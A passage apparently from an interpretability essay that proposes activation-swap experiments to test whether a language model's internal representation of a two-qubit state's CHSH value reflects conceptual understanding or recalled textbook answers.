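Even if both answers change, the signal might feed the explanation and the calculation separately, or the model might calculate first and base its explanation on the result. To find out which, the researchers could change only the later representation of the CHSH value and see whether the explanation changes too. Success would be good evidence of conceptual understanding in Beckmann and Queloz's sense, and some evidence that the model keeps track of the state it is reading about. It would not establish the third tier, because it would not show how the model gets from four amplitudes to the signal. Someone would have to trace the circuit to find out whether it multiplies, compares ratios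 or does something else.

Suppose the swap works on 70 of 100 states and a random change works on 4. The 30 states where the swap fails also need explaining. If most of them are textbook examples such as $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, the model may recall the answer for states it recognises and use the signal for states it has never seen. The researchers could test this by multiplying all four amplitudes of a textbook state by −1 and repeating the swap. The multiplication leaves the physics unchanged but makes the state look less familiar.
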